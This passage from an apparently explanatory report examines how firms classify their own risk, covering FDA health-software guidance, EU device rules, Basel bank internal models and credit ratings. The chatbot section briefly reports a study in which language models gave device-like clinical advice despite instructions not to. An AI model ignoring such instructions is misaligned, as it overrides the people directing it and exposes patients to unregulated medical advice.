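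Still, the original version would probably have failed the new test too, because the guidance excludes products that their makers call medical grade. At an FDA town hall on the guidance, the agency's Aneesh Deoras also said that notifications should not use colours that mark a result as abnormal. WHOOP therefore seems to have needed both the rule change and the revisions to its product, though the rule change mattered more.

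It is harder to say whether the risk fell. A falsely low reading can mislead someone with hypertension whatever the dial looks like. The main protection in the new policy is validation, and Deoras said that the FDA has no specific requirements for it. A maker's own tests can be enough, and the maker need not publish them, though the FDA may ask for a summary. This may be adequate, and the old policy may have been too strict. WHOOP stood by its accuracy and said the FDA had never questioned it. Henry Roberts, another FDA official at the town hall, said that the agency adapts its rules as it gains experience with a type of product. National Law Review's *Ringing in the New Year with Digital Health* (2026) instead links the change to the administration's emphasis on deregulation. The guidance contains no figures on how often these wearables mislead people, and we would need such figures to tell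 whether the FDA corrected an overcautious tier or put these products in a tier that is too low.

WHOOP's conduct is also hard to classify. It redrew a dial without changing the estimate, which resembles gaming, but it argued its case openly and the FDA accepted the result.

The new policy also gives makers a reason to tell users less. A resting heart rate of 100 beats per minute is an accepted clinical threshold for tachycardia, an abnormally fast heartbeat. Deoras explained that a wellness product may alert the user at that threshold, as long as the alert doesn't state the number or name the condition. It can report that the user's heart rate "was high over the past few days" and suggest seeing a doctor. The product applies the same threshold as a regulated one would, but it stays in the lower tier by leaving out two facts that would help the user look up the problem.

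Besides considering the maker's claims, the FDA excludes any product that pierces the skin, sits inside the body, or uses a technology, such as lasers, that is dangerous without specific controls. A glucose sensor with microneedles fails this test even if its maker markets it only to healthy people and tells diabetics not to use it. Makers can't avoid the test by changing their wording, but it protects against physical injury, while the main danger of health software is that someone will believe a wrong answer.

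### Software that advises doctors

The FDA also issued guidance on clinical decision support software on 6 January, then replaced it on 29 January with the version now in force, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). Under the Cures Act, this kind of software falls outside the device rules if it meets four conditions. It must not analyse medical images or signals from sensors and laboratory instruments. It must work from medical information such as symptoms and test results. Its recommendations must go to a health professional. That professional must be able to check the basis for them rather than rely mainly on the software.

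The FDA reads the third condition as covering software that offers options, not software that gives a specific answer. On that reading, a program that listed several suitable antibiotics could be exempt, while one that named a single antibiotic was a device. A maker could therefore have stayed in the lower tier by padding the list. The FDA now says it will not enforce the device rules against software that gives one recommendation if only one is "clinically appropriate" and the other conditions are met. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) notes that the agency has not changed its reading of the statute or defined "clinically appropriate". In practice, the developer will have to define the term.

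Most of the FDA's examples depend on what the software does, which an outsider can check more easily than intent. The agency will not pursue a program that estimates a patient's future risk of heart trouble from weight, smoking history, blood pressure and a blood test, but it will pursue one that uses the same information to predict an event in the next 24 hours. In urgent cases a doctor is unlikely to have time to check the reasoning, so the condition about independent review means little. Software that gives such recommendations to patients or carers counts as a device, although some of it may be covered by the FDA's other leniency policies.

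### Europe's reversal

The European Union has moved health software up a tier and may now move some of it back down. It sorts medical devices into four classes: I, IIa, IIb and III. Makers of ordinary Class I devices certify their own compliance, while devices in the higher classes need a certificate from a notified body, an independent organisation that governments authorise to assess devices. Under the old Medical Devices Directive, most software was in Class I, so no outsider checked it before sale.

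The Medical Device Regulation, which took effect in 2021, moved most of this software into higher risk classes. Its Rule 11 puts software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment in Class IIa or higher. The class rises to IIb if such a decision could cause a serious deterioration in someone's health, and to III if it could cause death or irreversible harm. The class depends on the severity of the possible harm but not on its likelihood. The rule also still depends on the maker's purpose, since it applies to software intended to inform medical decisions, so a company that successfully presents its app as a wellness product avoids it.

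In December 2025 the European Commission proposed revising the rule, and lawyers disagree about how much software would move to a lower class. On one reading, Class I would again be the default except for software used in more serious situations, so many simple apps would return to self-declaration. On the other reading, the exceptions are broad enough to keep most diagnostic and treatment software in Class IIa or above. Much would depend on how strictly the authorities interpreted "serious". The revision could also affect which software counts as high-risk under the AI Act, which, as adopted in 2024, treats AI in medical devices as high-risk only if the device needs a notified body. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, must agree to the proposal before it can become law, and Rule 11 applies unchanged until then.

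### Recalls of AI-enabled devices

Devices in the regulated tiers haven't necessarily been tested much either. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee et al., *JAMA Health Forum*, 2025) examined 950 FDA-authorised devices. Sixty of them (6.3%) had a total of 182 recall events, about 43% of them within a year of authorisation.

The timing suggests that a modest trial would have revealed some of the faults. But the 43% figure is partly due to how new many of the devices are. The number of AI devices has grown quickly, and a device that has been on sale for only ten months cannot have a recall in its third year. The figure also counts recalls rather than devices. Affected devices averaged three recalls each, so a few products with many recalls could account for much of it.

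Most recalled products lacked clinical validation, meaning evidence before sale of how they performed on patients or patient data. That doesn't by itself show that validation prevents recalls. If most AI devices lack validation, most recalled ones will too, even if validation makes no difference. Comparing recall rates for devices with and without validation would be more useful, though companies that validate their products may also differ in other ways.

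The Medical Republic's *AI health tools not actually tested on health outcomes* reports a review of 1,357 AI-enabled devices that the FDA had cleared by December 2025. Researchers had tested only three of them for whether they improved patients' health. Even for regulated products, then, there is little direct evidence of benefit, though this is a stricter test than clinical validation, which may only show that a program reads scans accurately.

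### Chatbots that give medical advice

The link between stated purpose and actual use is even weaker for general-purpose chatbots. People ask them about symptoms and drugs, although their makers offer them for general use. ECRI, a nonprofit that studies healthcare safety, ranked the misuse of chatbots first on its list of health technology hazards for 2026. According to EMARKETER's *Watchdog raises concerns over consumer use of health AI chatbots*, ECRI noted that ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and similar products are neither designed nor regulated for healthcare.

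*Unregulated large language models produce medical device-like output* (Weissman, Mankowitz and Kanter, 2025) found that two popular language models readily gave the kind of decision support that makes a program a medical device, across a range of scenarios. Penn LDI's *How AI's Growing Role in Nursing Raises Questions About Safety* adds that they did so even when the researchers had told them not to, and most often in simulated emergencies. The FDA is least willing to exempt decision software used in emergencies. Penn LDI also notes that these models would probably meet the criteria for a device if their makers marketed them for clinical decisions.

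The study appeared in March 2025, and newer models may behave differently. The legal problem doesn't depend on how often a particular model gives such advice, because a chatbot can function as a regulated device without its maker offering it as one. In this test, an instruction to avoid such advice did not reliably prevent it.

Some products come closer to an explicit medical purpose. Martin and Peile (2026), in *AI in Medicine*, argue that the intended use of ChatGPT Health includes diagnosis from symptoms and referral, which makes it an unregulated medical device. The FDA's reasoning in the WHOOP letter would support their case, because the agency treated people's actual use of the feature as evidence against the company's disclaimers. The 2026 wellness guidance is less useful to either side because it deals with wearables and, as the Congressional Research Service points out, doesn't specifically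 address AI-enabled products.

MedTech Dive reported that, as of September 2026, no medical device on the market used generative AI in a regulated way. The medical advice people get from chatbots therefore comes from products outside the FDA's device classes.

### The case for sorting by purpose

The best argument for classifying products by their stated purpose is that it spares harmless ones from review. A phone's camera can photograph a suspicious mole, and its microphone can record a cough. If the FDA classified products by what they could do, it would have to review phones, as well as apps that play relaxing music or count calories, and few of these would become safer as a result.

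Regulators can also check a product's stated purpose with little effort. The FDA built much of its case against WHOOP from the company's website, an article and two meetings, without testing the band. Companies need to tell customers what a product is for, so they can't easily hide a medical purpose while profiting from it. Restricting the claims may itself reduce risk, because people are likely to trust a "medical-grade" reading more than a wellness estimate.

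WHOOP's case partly supports this argument. The FDA was already questioning the company in May 2025, and the company eventually changed its labelling. But the feature stayed available during the eleven months between the warning and the closeout letter, and the dispute ended only after the FDA relaxed its policy.

Chatbots are harder to classify by stated purpose, because people use them for medical questions even when their makers don't advertise that use. A wrong answer about chest pain can do harm even if the chatbot is sold as a general-purpose product, so a regulator that relies on advertisements will miss much of the risk. But classifying every product by its actual uses would cover too much, because people also look up their symptoms in search engines and books. The WHOOP letter suggests a narrower approach, in which the FDA would count a medical use if the product's design readily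 serves it and the maker knows that people rely on it.

The FDA is now considering criteria that depend less on what the maker says. It published a discussion paper on generative AI in medical devices on 18 August (FDA, 2026). The paper's proposed risk assessment starts with what a function does and how serious a wrong output could be, according to Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026). The paper also lists unclear boundaries of intended use among the risks of these products. The FDA asked for comments by 19 October and received more than 500, which gave widely differing advice, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. The paper changes no rules, so chatbot makers still decide first whether their products have a medical purpose.

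## Bank capital: letting banks estimate their own risk

Large banks estimate how likely each borrower is to default, and these estimates help determine how much of their shareholders' money the banks must use to fund their loans. This is a more technical judgement than the one health software companies make when they decide what their products are for.

That money is the bank's capital, also called equity. It comes from selling shares and keeping profits, and the bank doesn't have to pay it back as it would a deposit. Suppose a bank lends €100 to a furniture maker, using €92 of deposits and €8 of capital. If the furniture maker fails and repays only €95, the shareholders lose €5 and the depositors lose nothing. If it repays only €90, the capital is gone and the bank is €2 short of what it owes its depositors.

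Shareholders often prefer less capital than this. If the loan earns €0.80 a year after costs, they earn 10% on €8 of capital but nearly 20% on €4. Deposit insurance or a government rescue may also cover part of any loss that exceeds the capital, so shareholders don't bear the full cost of a failure. Regulators therefore set a minimum.

The minimum depends on the type of loan. Each loan has a risk weight, a percentage that is higher for riskier loans, and the basic international rule is

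required capital = 8% × risk weight × amount of the loan.

The furniture maker's loan needs €8 of capital at a risk weight of 100% and €4 at a weight of 50%. A bank's risk-weighted assets are the sum of all its assets, each multiplied by its weight, so the bank can meet the minimum either by raising capital or by getting lower weights.

### From broad categories to banks' own models

The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, a group of central banks and supervisors that sets international standards, introduced risk weights in 1988 in its first agreement, Basel I, which put assets into a few broad categories. *The Manipulation of Basel Risk-Weights* (Mariathasan and Merrouche, 2013) gives the examples of 0% for cash, 20% for claims on banks in developed countries, 50% for home mortgages and 100% for consumer loans. Loans to companies also had a weight of 100%, regardless of the company's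 financial health.

This was easy to check but badly calibrated. Suppose the electricity network pays the bank a margin of €1 a year on a €100 loan, with an expected loss of €0.05, and the restaurant pays €4 on the same amount, with an expected loss of €1.50. Both loans need €8 of capital, so after expected losses the bank earns about 12% on its capital from the network and 31% from the restaurant. Banks therefore had a reason to hold the riskiest assets in each category, and they could sell the safer ones through securitisation.

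Basel II, which the Committee published in 2004, was meant to fix this. It kept a standard approach with fixed weights, under which a company without an external credit rating still had a weight of 100%. It also let banks apply to use the internal ratings-based approach, in which they use their own models to estimate inputs to a formula for the risk weight. The main input is the probability of default (PD), the chance that the borrower will default within a year. The others are the share of the loan the bank would lose in a default, the amount the borrower would owe at that point, and the time left on the loan. In the foundation version, banks estimate only the PD and use standard values for the rest, while in the advanced version they estimate all four.

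Supervisors had to approve each model, but the bank designed and ran it. This is self-classification on a much finer scale than in the earlier cases. A device maker chooses among a few classes, while a bank using internal models can get almost any risk weight. The formula has no thresholds, so supervisors can't look for bunching around them, but any reduction in a risk estimate lowers the capital the bank must hold.

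### Why small cuts in low estimates matter

Korsgaard (2019), in *Risk and Risk Weights*, sets out the model behind the formula. It assumes that a borrower's fortunes depend on its own luck, *Z*, and on the state of the economy, *F*, both of which follow a standard bell curve. A correlation parameter, *ρ*, determines how much the economy matters. The borrower defaults if

√(1 − *ρ*²) × *Z* + *ρ* × *F* < *t*,

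where the threshold *t* is set so that defaults occur at the rate the bank has estimated. The formula then assumes an economy so bad that only one year in a thousand would be worse, and works out the probability of default in that year:

stressed PD = *N*( [*N*⁻¹(PD) + *ρ* × *N*⁻¹(0.999)] / √(1 − *ρ*²) ).

Here *N* converts a point on the bell curve into the probability of a result below it, and *N*⁻¹ does the reverse. The bank should already cover its ordinary losses through the interest it charges and its provisions, so the risk weight is proportional to the stressed PD minus the ordinary PD.

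If *ρ* = 0.4, a borrower with an ordinary PD of 1% has a stressed PD of 11.7%. The capital has to cover the difference of 10.7 percentage points, multiplied by the share of the loan that the bank would lose in a default. The real formula also varies *ρ* with the PD and adjusts for the length of the loan.

If a bank lowers its estimate of a borrower's probability of default (PD) by 0.1 percentage points, the required capital falls by about 1% when the estimate starts at 5%, but by about 41% when it starts at 0.2%. Very safe borrowers default mostly when the whole economy is in trouble, so their stressed PD is a large multiple of their ordinary one. The stressed PD is more than 21 times the ordinary PD when the ordinary PD is 0.1%, but less than 7 times when it is 5%.

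The estimates that save the most capital are the hardest to check. Suppose a bank reports a PD of 0.1% for 1,000 companies when the true figure is 0.2%, so it should expect two defaults a year rather than one. If defaults are independent and a supervisor intervenes after four or more in a year, the supervisor will catch this bank about 14% of the time. The same rule will wrongly flag a bank whose 0.1% estimate is correct about 2% of the time. If the supervisor instead uses five years of data and intervenes after ten or more defaults, the chance of catching the first bank rises to about 54%. Defaults actually come in clusters, which makes the bias harder to detect.

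### One company, two estimates

Germany's introduction of Basel II in 2007 allowed an unusually good test of whether banks reported lower risk when it saved them capital. *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2022) used the German central bank's credit register, which records loans of €1.5 million or more. Of the 1,603 banks in the data, 45 applied to use internal models, and they accounted for about half of the loans.

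A bank had to move its loans to the new approach in stages. It divided them into portfolios, usually by business unit, and supervisors approved the models for each portfolio separately over up to five years. Once a portfolio had moved, the bank couldn't move it back or pick out individual loans. Meanwhile, the bank had to report probabilities of default (PDs) for the portfolios still waiting, but these estimates didn't affect its capital requirement.

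From 2008 to 2012, the banks reported an average probability of default of 1.8% for loans where the estimate affected their capital requirements, but 2.6% of those loans defaulted within a year. For loans where the estimate didn't affect capital requirements, they reported an average of 2.6%, and 2.2% defaulted. The recession of 2008–9 can't easily explain the underestimates, because the same banks' estimates for the second group were slightly too high over the same period.

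The two sets of loans might still have differed in some other way, so Behn and colleagues compared the PDs that two of these banks gave the same company in the same year, when one bank's loan was in an approved portfolio and the other's was in a portfolio still awaiting approval. German loan contracts commonly treat a default on one loan as a default on all of them, so a PD describes the company rather than the loan, and both banks were estimating the same number. The PDs were 22 to 29% lower in the approved portfolios, where they affected capital. This resembles the comparison of French companies' tax and payroll records, except that here both assessments come from banks and only one bank gains from a low figure.

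The median probability of default (PD) was 0.38%. If that was 22 to 29% below the correct figure, the correct PD was between 0.49% and 0.54%, and banks should have held between €5.85 and €6.09 of capital for each €100 of unsecured lending instead of €5.19.

The approved models were better at predicting which borrowers would default, but their estimates were too low overall. This happened even though banks also had to start with portfolios that had well-performing models and plenty of data.

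The gap between estimates and actual defaults was widest for the borrowers that banks rated safest. Behn and colleagues sorted the loans under the new approach into four equal groups by reported PD and worked out the capital that each €100 of unsecured lending would need:

| Reported PD | Actual default rate ÷ reported PD | Capital using reported PDs | Capital using actual default rates |
|---|---|---|---|
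| Up to 0.1% | about 9 | €1.90 | €6.10 |
| 0.1% to 0.4% | 4.5 | €3.90 | €7.80 |
| 0.4% to 1.1% | 2.7 | €6.70 | €9.40 |
| Above 1.1% | 1.2 | €13.50 | €14.30 |

Random error could explain part of this pattern, because the lowest estimates in any sample will include many that are low by accident. But it should also make the highest estimates too high, and those were too low as well.

Using actual default rates would have raised the required capital for the unsecured part of these loans by €34.7 billion, or 76%. About €24.4 billion of the increase came from the group with the lowest reported default probabilities. The calculation is rough and covers only five years, so it can't establish exactly how much capital the banks should have had. Unlike the 22 to 29% gap, which compares one bank's estimates with another's, it compares estimates with actual default rates.

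### Did the banks know?

The interest rates suggest that banks knew these loans were riskier than their estimates implied. Banks charged an average of 8.8% on loans where the estimated probability of default affected capital and 7.9% on the others, and they charged more even when lending to the same company in the same year. If they had believed these loans were safer, competition should have pushed the rates down. The credit register doesn't record interest rates, so the researchers reconstructed them from loan balances and company accounts for a much smaller sample. Rates can also reflect more than default risk. The researchers considered whether these loans were more likely to default together in a downturn, but found that they defaulted more often in both good and bad years.

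The banks with more to gain also reported lower PDs. Among loans to the same company in the same year, PDs were lower at banks with less capital and at banks that relied more on lending for their income. Larger banks understated risk less.

The bias was concentrated in new loans. Banks do not seem to have cut their estimates for existing loans, since the PD didn't change significantly when an existing relationship moved to the new approach. Under that approach, banks underestimated defaults by about 0.8 percentage points more in 2009, and 1 point more in 2010, on loans made in the year after the reform than on loans made in the year before. Loans still under the standard approach showed no such difference.

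Behn and colleagues infer that the reform changed what banks put into their models. A loan officer who doubts a company's managers can include those doubts in the assessment or leave them out, and after the reform, leaving them out reduced the capital the bank had to hold. The approved model stays the same, but its predictions get worse because its inputs are less complete. A supervisor would find this form of Goodhart's law harder to spot than a sudden cut in hundreds of existing estimates.

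A more innocent explanation is that each bank expanded its lending to companies that its own model happened to rate too favourably. Each model could then have been right on average before the reform and too optimistic about the loans the bank made afterwards. The researchers can't rule this out, but it doesn't fit well with the higher interest rates. They also say they are not accusing the banks of outright fraud. The pattern looks like gaming, but the data don't show anyone deciding to lower a particular estimate.

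Supervisors had less evidence than the researchers did. They examined hundreds of models one at a time, so they had fewer defaults to learn from, and they didn't see the interest rates. The comparison also depended on the slow transition to the new approach. Once every portfolio has moved, both banks lending to a company have a reason to report a low PD, so their agreement is weak evidence that the PD is accurate.

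The reform also shifted lending toward banks that adopted internal models, which increased their lending by about 9% relative to banks that didn't. Only large banks could afford the models, so the capital savings went to the banks whose failure would do the most damage.

### Evidence from other countries

Mariathasan and Merrouche studied 115 banks in 21 developed countries from 2004 to 2010, all of which eventually won approval to use internal models. After approval, a bank's average risk weight fell by 2.9 percentage points, from a typical level of 51.5%. For the average bank, this raised the reported ratio of capital to risk-weighted assets from 10.57% to 11.21% without any new capital.

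Risk weights can fall for reasons other than gaming. Mariathasan and Merrouche consider three: banks may have moved into safer assets, measured risk more accurately than Basel I did, or made honest mistakes in their models. Regulators also intended some of the fall, to reward banks for adopting the new approach.

To separate these explanations, the researchers looked at where the fall was largest. The fall was concentrated in banks with little capital, which had the most to gain. It was smaller in countries with stronger external audits and larger where supervisors had many model-using banks to oversee. An honest modelling mistake shouldn't depend on how busy the supervisor is. Among banks that later failed or needed a rescue, average risk weights rose beforehand at those using the standard approach, as one would expect, but fell at weakly capitalised banks using internal models.

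The evidence against the explanation that banks moved into safer assets is weaker. When the researchers controlled for the types of loan each bank held, the effect of approval was no longer statistically significant in one version of the test, though only 148 observations remained. They conclude that there was probably more than one cause, but that manipulation is the only explanation all their tests support. A VoxEU article describes a similar trend at Europe's 50 largest banking groups, whose average risk weights fell between 2008 and 2014 even though credit risk was rising in most countries.

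Plosser and Santos, in a 2014 staff report for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, studied American loans that several banks had made jointly. As in the German test, the banks each estimated the risk of the same borrower, and those with less capital tended to give lower estimates. Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng (2017) studied trading instead of lending. Banks report how much they could lose from trading under all but the worst conditions, so supervisors can count how often actual losses exceed the reported figure. According to Sizova's *Banks' Next Top Model* (2021), the study found that banks with large trading operations in early 2006 had losses above their reported figures more often between 2006 and 2013.

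### What internal models do well

Korsgaard expected risk weights to be a poor guide to risk and was surprised by the results. In the European Banking Authority's 2018 stress test, which covered 48 large banks, risk weights explained about half of the variation in projected credit losses. The banks made these projections themselves, often with models similar to those behind their risk weights, so the same error could affect both. But risk weights were also related to a measure of risk derived from share prices, which doesn't depend on the banks' models. That measure explained future credit losses better than the risk weights did, especially for banks that used internal models.

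Korsgaard also cites two studies that found benefits from internal models. Cucinelli and colleagues (2016) found stronger risk management at banks that use them, and Barakova and Palvia (2014) found that the models' estimates correlated closely with how loans later performed.

These findings are compatible with the German ones. If a bank halves every PD, its estimates still rank borrowers correctly and correlate strongly with defaults. The ranking helps the bank decide whom to lend to, but its required capital also depends on the level of the estimates. Correlation studies can therefore support using the models inside a bank, but they don't show that the resulting capital requirements are high enough.

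### Comparing and correcting models

Supervisors can ask several banks to assess the same borrowers and then question the banks whose risk estimates are unusually low. When Britain's Financial Services Authority gave banks a common portfolio to assess, their models produced a wide range of capital requirements. The European Banking Authority now compares banks' risk weights every year and finds that observable differences in their assets explain most of the variation.

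These exercises are good at finding outliers, but they can't detect a bias that all the banks share. To find one, supervisors also need to compare the estimates with actual defaults, ideally using data pooled from many banks, and with the interest rates that banks charge.

The European Central Bank began a more intensive check in 2017, a targeted review of internal models with more than 200 on-site examinations and around 100 staff. GlobalCapital's *ECB* reports that the review was expected to raise risk-weighted assets by 12% and lower the banks' main capital ratio by 0.71 percentage points. Supervisors can also make a bank hold extra capital when its model has flaws, a practice that Beyer and Kund examine in *Severity over quantity*. The size of the expected correction suggests that inspection can recover a good deal of missing capital, though it takes many skilled staff, and banks keep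 changing their loans and models.

### Backstops

Regulators can also limit how much capital a bank can save through low estimates, whether or not anyone can prove the estimates wrong. The final Basel III rules, which the Committee completed in 2017, include two such limits.

The leverage ratio compares capital with total assets and ignores risk weights. The international minimum is 3%. A bank with €1,000 billion of assets and an average risk weight of 30% needs €24 billion of capital under the 8% rule but €30 billion under the leverage ratio, so it would save no capital by lowering its risk estimates further. However, as long as the leverage ratio is the stricter requirement, another €100 of risky loans needs no more capital than another €100 of government bonds. The ratio also depends on honest accounts. Mariathasan and Merrouche cite research showing that banks overvalued property-related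 assets, which makes even an unweighted ratio look better than it should.

The output floor takes risk into account through the regulators' weights. When a bank uses its own models, the total risk-weighted assets used to set its capital requirement can't be less than 72.5% of the total under the standard approach. If the standard approach gives €500 billion, the floor is €362.5 billion, and the bank needs at least 8% of that, or €29 billion, in capital even if its models give a much lower figure.

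A bank can still understate its risk as long as it stays above the floor. Suppose its honest estimate of risk-weighted assets would be €420 billion. It could report €57.5 billion less before reaching the floor, which would reduce its required capital by €4.6 billion. If another bank had unusually safe loans and an honest estimate of €300 billion, the floor would make it hold more capital than its risk warrants. The floor prevents the largest understatements, but it doesn't make any bank's estimates more accurate. Basel III also sets minimum PDs, which matter most for the very low estimates that save the most capital.

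### Penalties for low estimates

Colliard (2019) proposed that regulators penalise a bank that reports low risk and then has abnormally high losses. In Colliard's theoretical model, an honest bank occasionally pays the penalty through bad luck, but a bank that understates its risk pays it more often, so a large enough penalty makes honest reporting cheaper.

Regulators already do something similar for trading risk. Under the rules Sizova describes, required capital is proportional to

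(3 + penalty) × reported risk,

and the penalty rises with the number of times that losses exceed the reported figure. Suppose a bank's true risk is 10 and the penalty for repeated underreporting is 1. An honest bank holds 3 × 10 = 30 units of capital. A bank that reports 5 and pays the penalty holds only 4 × 5 = 20. Unless the supervisor also withdraws approval for the model or takes some other action, the bank comes out ahead.

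Sizova's study of 19 banks in the United States, Canada and Europe, covering 2002 to 2016, found that the penalties gave banks only a weak incentive to improve their models. Penalised banks were slightly more likely to report switching to a model that implied a higher capital requirement, but the new models performed worse. After American regulators changed their rules in 2013 to capture trading risk better, reported risk fell and losses exceeded it more often. Basel III halves the penalties, which Sizova argues will make truthful reporting less likely.

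A larger penalty would fall due just after the bank has suffered heavy losses, when it may be unable to pay and when taking its capital could push it into failure. Sizova's model therefore caps the penalty at what the bank can afford. Risk estimates are also harder to check for ordinary loans than for trading, because a trading desk produces a result every day, while a loan to a safe company may go decades without a default.

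### Coarse rules or fine ones?

If supervisors can't tell whether a borrower's probability of default (PD) is 0.1% or 0.2%, it may be better not to base capital requirements on the difference. Glaeser and Shleifer (2001) argued more generally that a coarse rule can work better than a sophisticated one when enforcement is difficult. A supervisor can see from the contract that a loan is to a company, but needs years of data to check the company's PD. Some banks have more than 100 risk models with thousands of parameters, and Andrew Haldane of the Bank of England put the effective number of risk categories under Basel II at about 200,000.

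The German results give this argument some support. Loans under the advanced version, where banks estimate more of the inputs, had lower risk weights but higher losses than loans under the foundation version. But the difference was not statistically significant in the strictest tests, and Mariathasan and Merrouche found no extra fall in risk weights at banks approved for the advanced version.

If supervisors built the models, that would remove the most obvious conflict of interest, but Behn and colleagues doubt it would solve the problem. Banks would still choose the borrowers and supply much of the information, so they could learn which risks the supervisors' model missed and take more of them.

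The main objection to coarse rules is that they bring back the problem Basel II was supposed to solve. If the electricity network and the restaurant need the same €8 of capital, banks again have a reason to prefer the restaurant. They can act on it without misreporting anything, and the supervisor sees a bank that follows the rules. Coarse weights can also make credit needlessly expensive for safe borrowers. Behn and colleagues acknowledge that internal models may have improved the allocation of credit while lowering total capital, but they don't try to weigh the two effects.

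The choice therefore depends on which error is larger and easier to correct. For the safest companies, the German banks' models required less than a third of the capital that actual defaults implied, and defaults are so rare that checking the models takes years. The case for simple weights or high minimum estimates is strong here. For consumer loans and small mortgages, a bank may have hundreds of thousands of similar borrowers and a steady flow of defaults, so a supervisor has a much better chance of catching a biased model.

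### The American proposal to drop credit models

The United States is moving towards coarser rules. Its largest banks currently calculate their capital requirements twice, once with standard weights and once with internal models, and must satisfy both. A 2023 proposal to overhaul this system and a 2024 revision of it did not take effect. The first would have raised capital requirements for the affected banks by an estimated 16%, and the second by 9% for the most systemically important ones, according to EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework* (2026).

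On 19 March 2026 the Federal Reserve and two other banking regulators replaced the 2023 plan with new proposals, which Orrick's *Federal banking regulators propose updates to modernize regulatory capital framework* (2026) summarises. Banks with at least $700 billion in assets would make a single calculation using standardised methods. They would no longer use their own models for credit risk or operational risk, which covers losses from causes such as fraud, lawsuits and computer failures. For trading risk, the main measure would change from the size of loss at which the worst cases begin to the average loss across those cases.

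Although the proposals would take the models away, the Fed estimated that, together with planned changes to its stress tests, they would lower requirements for the highest-quality capital by 4.8% at the largest banks, 5.2% at the next tier down and 7.8% at smaller ones. Part of the reduction comes from lower standard weights for loans to companies and other assets. Large banks would have less opportunity to understate their credit risk, but if the new standard weights are too low, every bank that uses them will hold too little capital, even if none of them games the rules.

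The regulators took comments until 18 June. *Fed set to finalize 'Basel' bank capital rules by end of year* (Schroeder, 2026) reports that on 1 December Michelle Bowman, the Fed's vice chair for supervision, told Congress she expected the Fed to vote on the final rules by the end of the year. *The Fed Votes Thursday on Bank Capital* (Gayed, 2026) gives the date of the vote as 10 December.

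## Credit ratings as risk tiers: mortgage securities and insurers' private loans

Regulators who don't trust a bank's own estimate of its risk can use an outsider's. For decades they used credit ratings, the grades that agencies such as Moody's, Standard & Poor's (S&P) and Fitch give to bonds. The grades run from AAA, the safest, through AA, A and BBB to BB and below, with plus and minus steps in between. Investors call bonds rated BBB− or higher investment grade and the rest high-yield or junk.

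*The Credit Rating Crisis* (Benmelech and Dlugosz, 2010) describes how regulators turned rating agencies' private opinions into official risk tiers. Ratings helped determine how much capital banks, insurers and brokers needed, and which bonds pension funds and money market funds could buy.

The company selling a bond usually picks the rating agency and pays for the rating. It wants a high rating, which attracts more buyers and lowers the interest it has to offer. Buyers don't necessarily want a stricter rating, because a bank or insurer that buys a generously rated bond needs less capital for it and can still collect the higher interest that a riskier bond pays.

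### Turning mortgages into top-rated bonds

Ratings mattered most in securitisation, in which a bank pools loans and sells bonds backed by the payments on them. The bonds come in tranches, which take losses in a fixed order. If an issuer divides $100 million of mortgages into a top tranche of $95 million and a bottom tranche of $5 million, the bottom tranche takes the first $5 million of losses. A $3 million loss doesn't affect the top tranche, but a $15 million loss wipes out the bottom tranche and costs holders of the top one $10 million. Real deals had more tranches, and typically 70 to 85% of the bonds were rated AAA. An investor barred from buying B-rated company loans could buy a AAA bond backed by a pool of them.

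Before 2008, American rules gave home mortgages a risk weight of 50% and AAA tranches a weight of 20%. A bank that kept the 100 of mortgages needed

100 × 50% × 8% = 4.00 of capital.

If it securitised them, sold the bottom tranche and kept the top one, it needed

95 × 20% × 8% = 1.52.

The buyers of the bottom tranche now take the first 5 of losses, so this saving of 62% doesn't by itself show that the top tranche was under-classified. The bank's capital would last until the pool had lost 6.52, compared with 4 if it had kept the whole loans. The danger is that the bank could use the capital it saves to hold more top tranches. With 4 of capital, it could hold 100 of mortgages or 250 of top tranches. If the pools lost 15%, it would lose 15 on the mortgages but about 26 on the tranches.

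### Conduits that left the risk with the bank

Banks also cut their capital requirements without selling even the first losses. Acharya, Schnabl and Suarez (2013), in *Securitization without risk transfer*, studied conduits, companies that banks set up to hold mortgage securities and other assets off their own balance sheets. A conduit typically bought assets lasting three to five years and funded them with commercial paper, short-term debt it had to replace every 30 days or less. The sponsoring bank guaranteed the paper, which helped the paper earn the top rating that its main buyers, money market funds, needed.

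The capital requirement depended on the kind of guarantee. If a bank promised to repay investors even if the assets defaulted, it needed as much capital as if it held the assets itself. If it promised to repay them only while the assets were not in default, regulators treated the promise as protection against a temporary shortage of cash and required little or no capital. Banks therefore defined default so that the paper would almost always fall due before the assets counted as being in default. Investors got nearly the same protection under either contract, but from 2004 the second required only a tenth of the capital, or 0.40 instead of 4.00 for every 100 of mortgages.

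This was regulatory arbitrage, and American regulators allowed it. They had considered a much higher requirement after the collapse of Enron, which had hidden debt in similar companies, but in July 2004 they settled on 10%. Conduits' commercial paper doubled from $650 billion in January 2004 to $1.3 trillion in July 2007. Citigroup's conduits had issued $93 billion of it at the start of 2007, slightly more than the bank's core capital.

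In August 2007 investors stopped renewing the paper. Every investor with the second kind of guarantee got their money back, and only 2.5% of all conduit paper went into default by the end of 2008, which shows that little risk had left the banks. The banks bore most of the losses, which Acharya and colleagues estimate at $68 billion to $204 billion, assuming a loss of 5 to 15% on the assets.

Differences between banks also suggest that the motive was to save capital. Banks with less equity relative to their assets issued more paper with the capital-saving guarantee, but not more paper with other guarantees. Banks in Spain and Portugal, where regulators didn't allow the saving, sponsored no conduits.

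### Why the ratings failed

Moody's downgraded 36,346 tranches in 2007 and 2008, and nearly a third of them had been AAA, according to Benmelech and Dlugosz. Securities backed by subprime mortgages, which are loans to borrowers with weak credit histories, did worst. The US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations reported in 2011 that agencies had later cut more than 90% of the AAA ratings on such securities from 2006 and 2007 to junk. Downgrades are revised opinions, not losses, so these counts overstate how much AAA investors lost. But regulators based capital rules on the ratings, and the original ratings were badly wrong.

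One explanation is rating shopping, in which an issuer approaches several agencies and uses the most generous rating. Benmelech and Dlugosz tested for it in about 30,000 tranches. Tranches with only one rating are the most likely to result from shopping, since the issuer may have discarded other ratings. Among tranches of the same type and year, those with one rating were about 6 percentage points more likely to be downgraded than the others. Among AAA tranches, the gap between those with one rating and those with two was 13.8 points.

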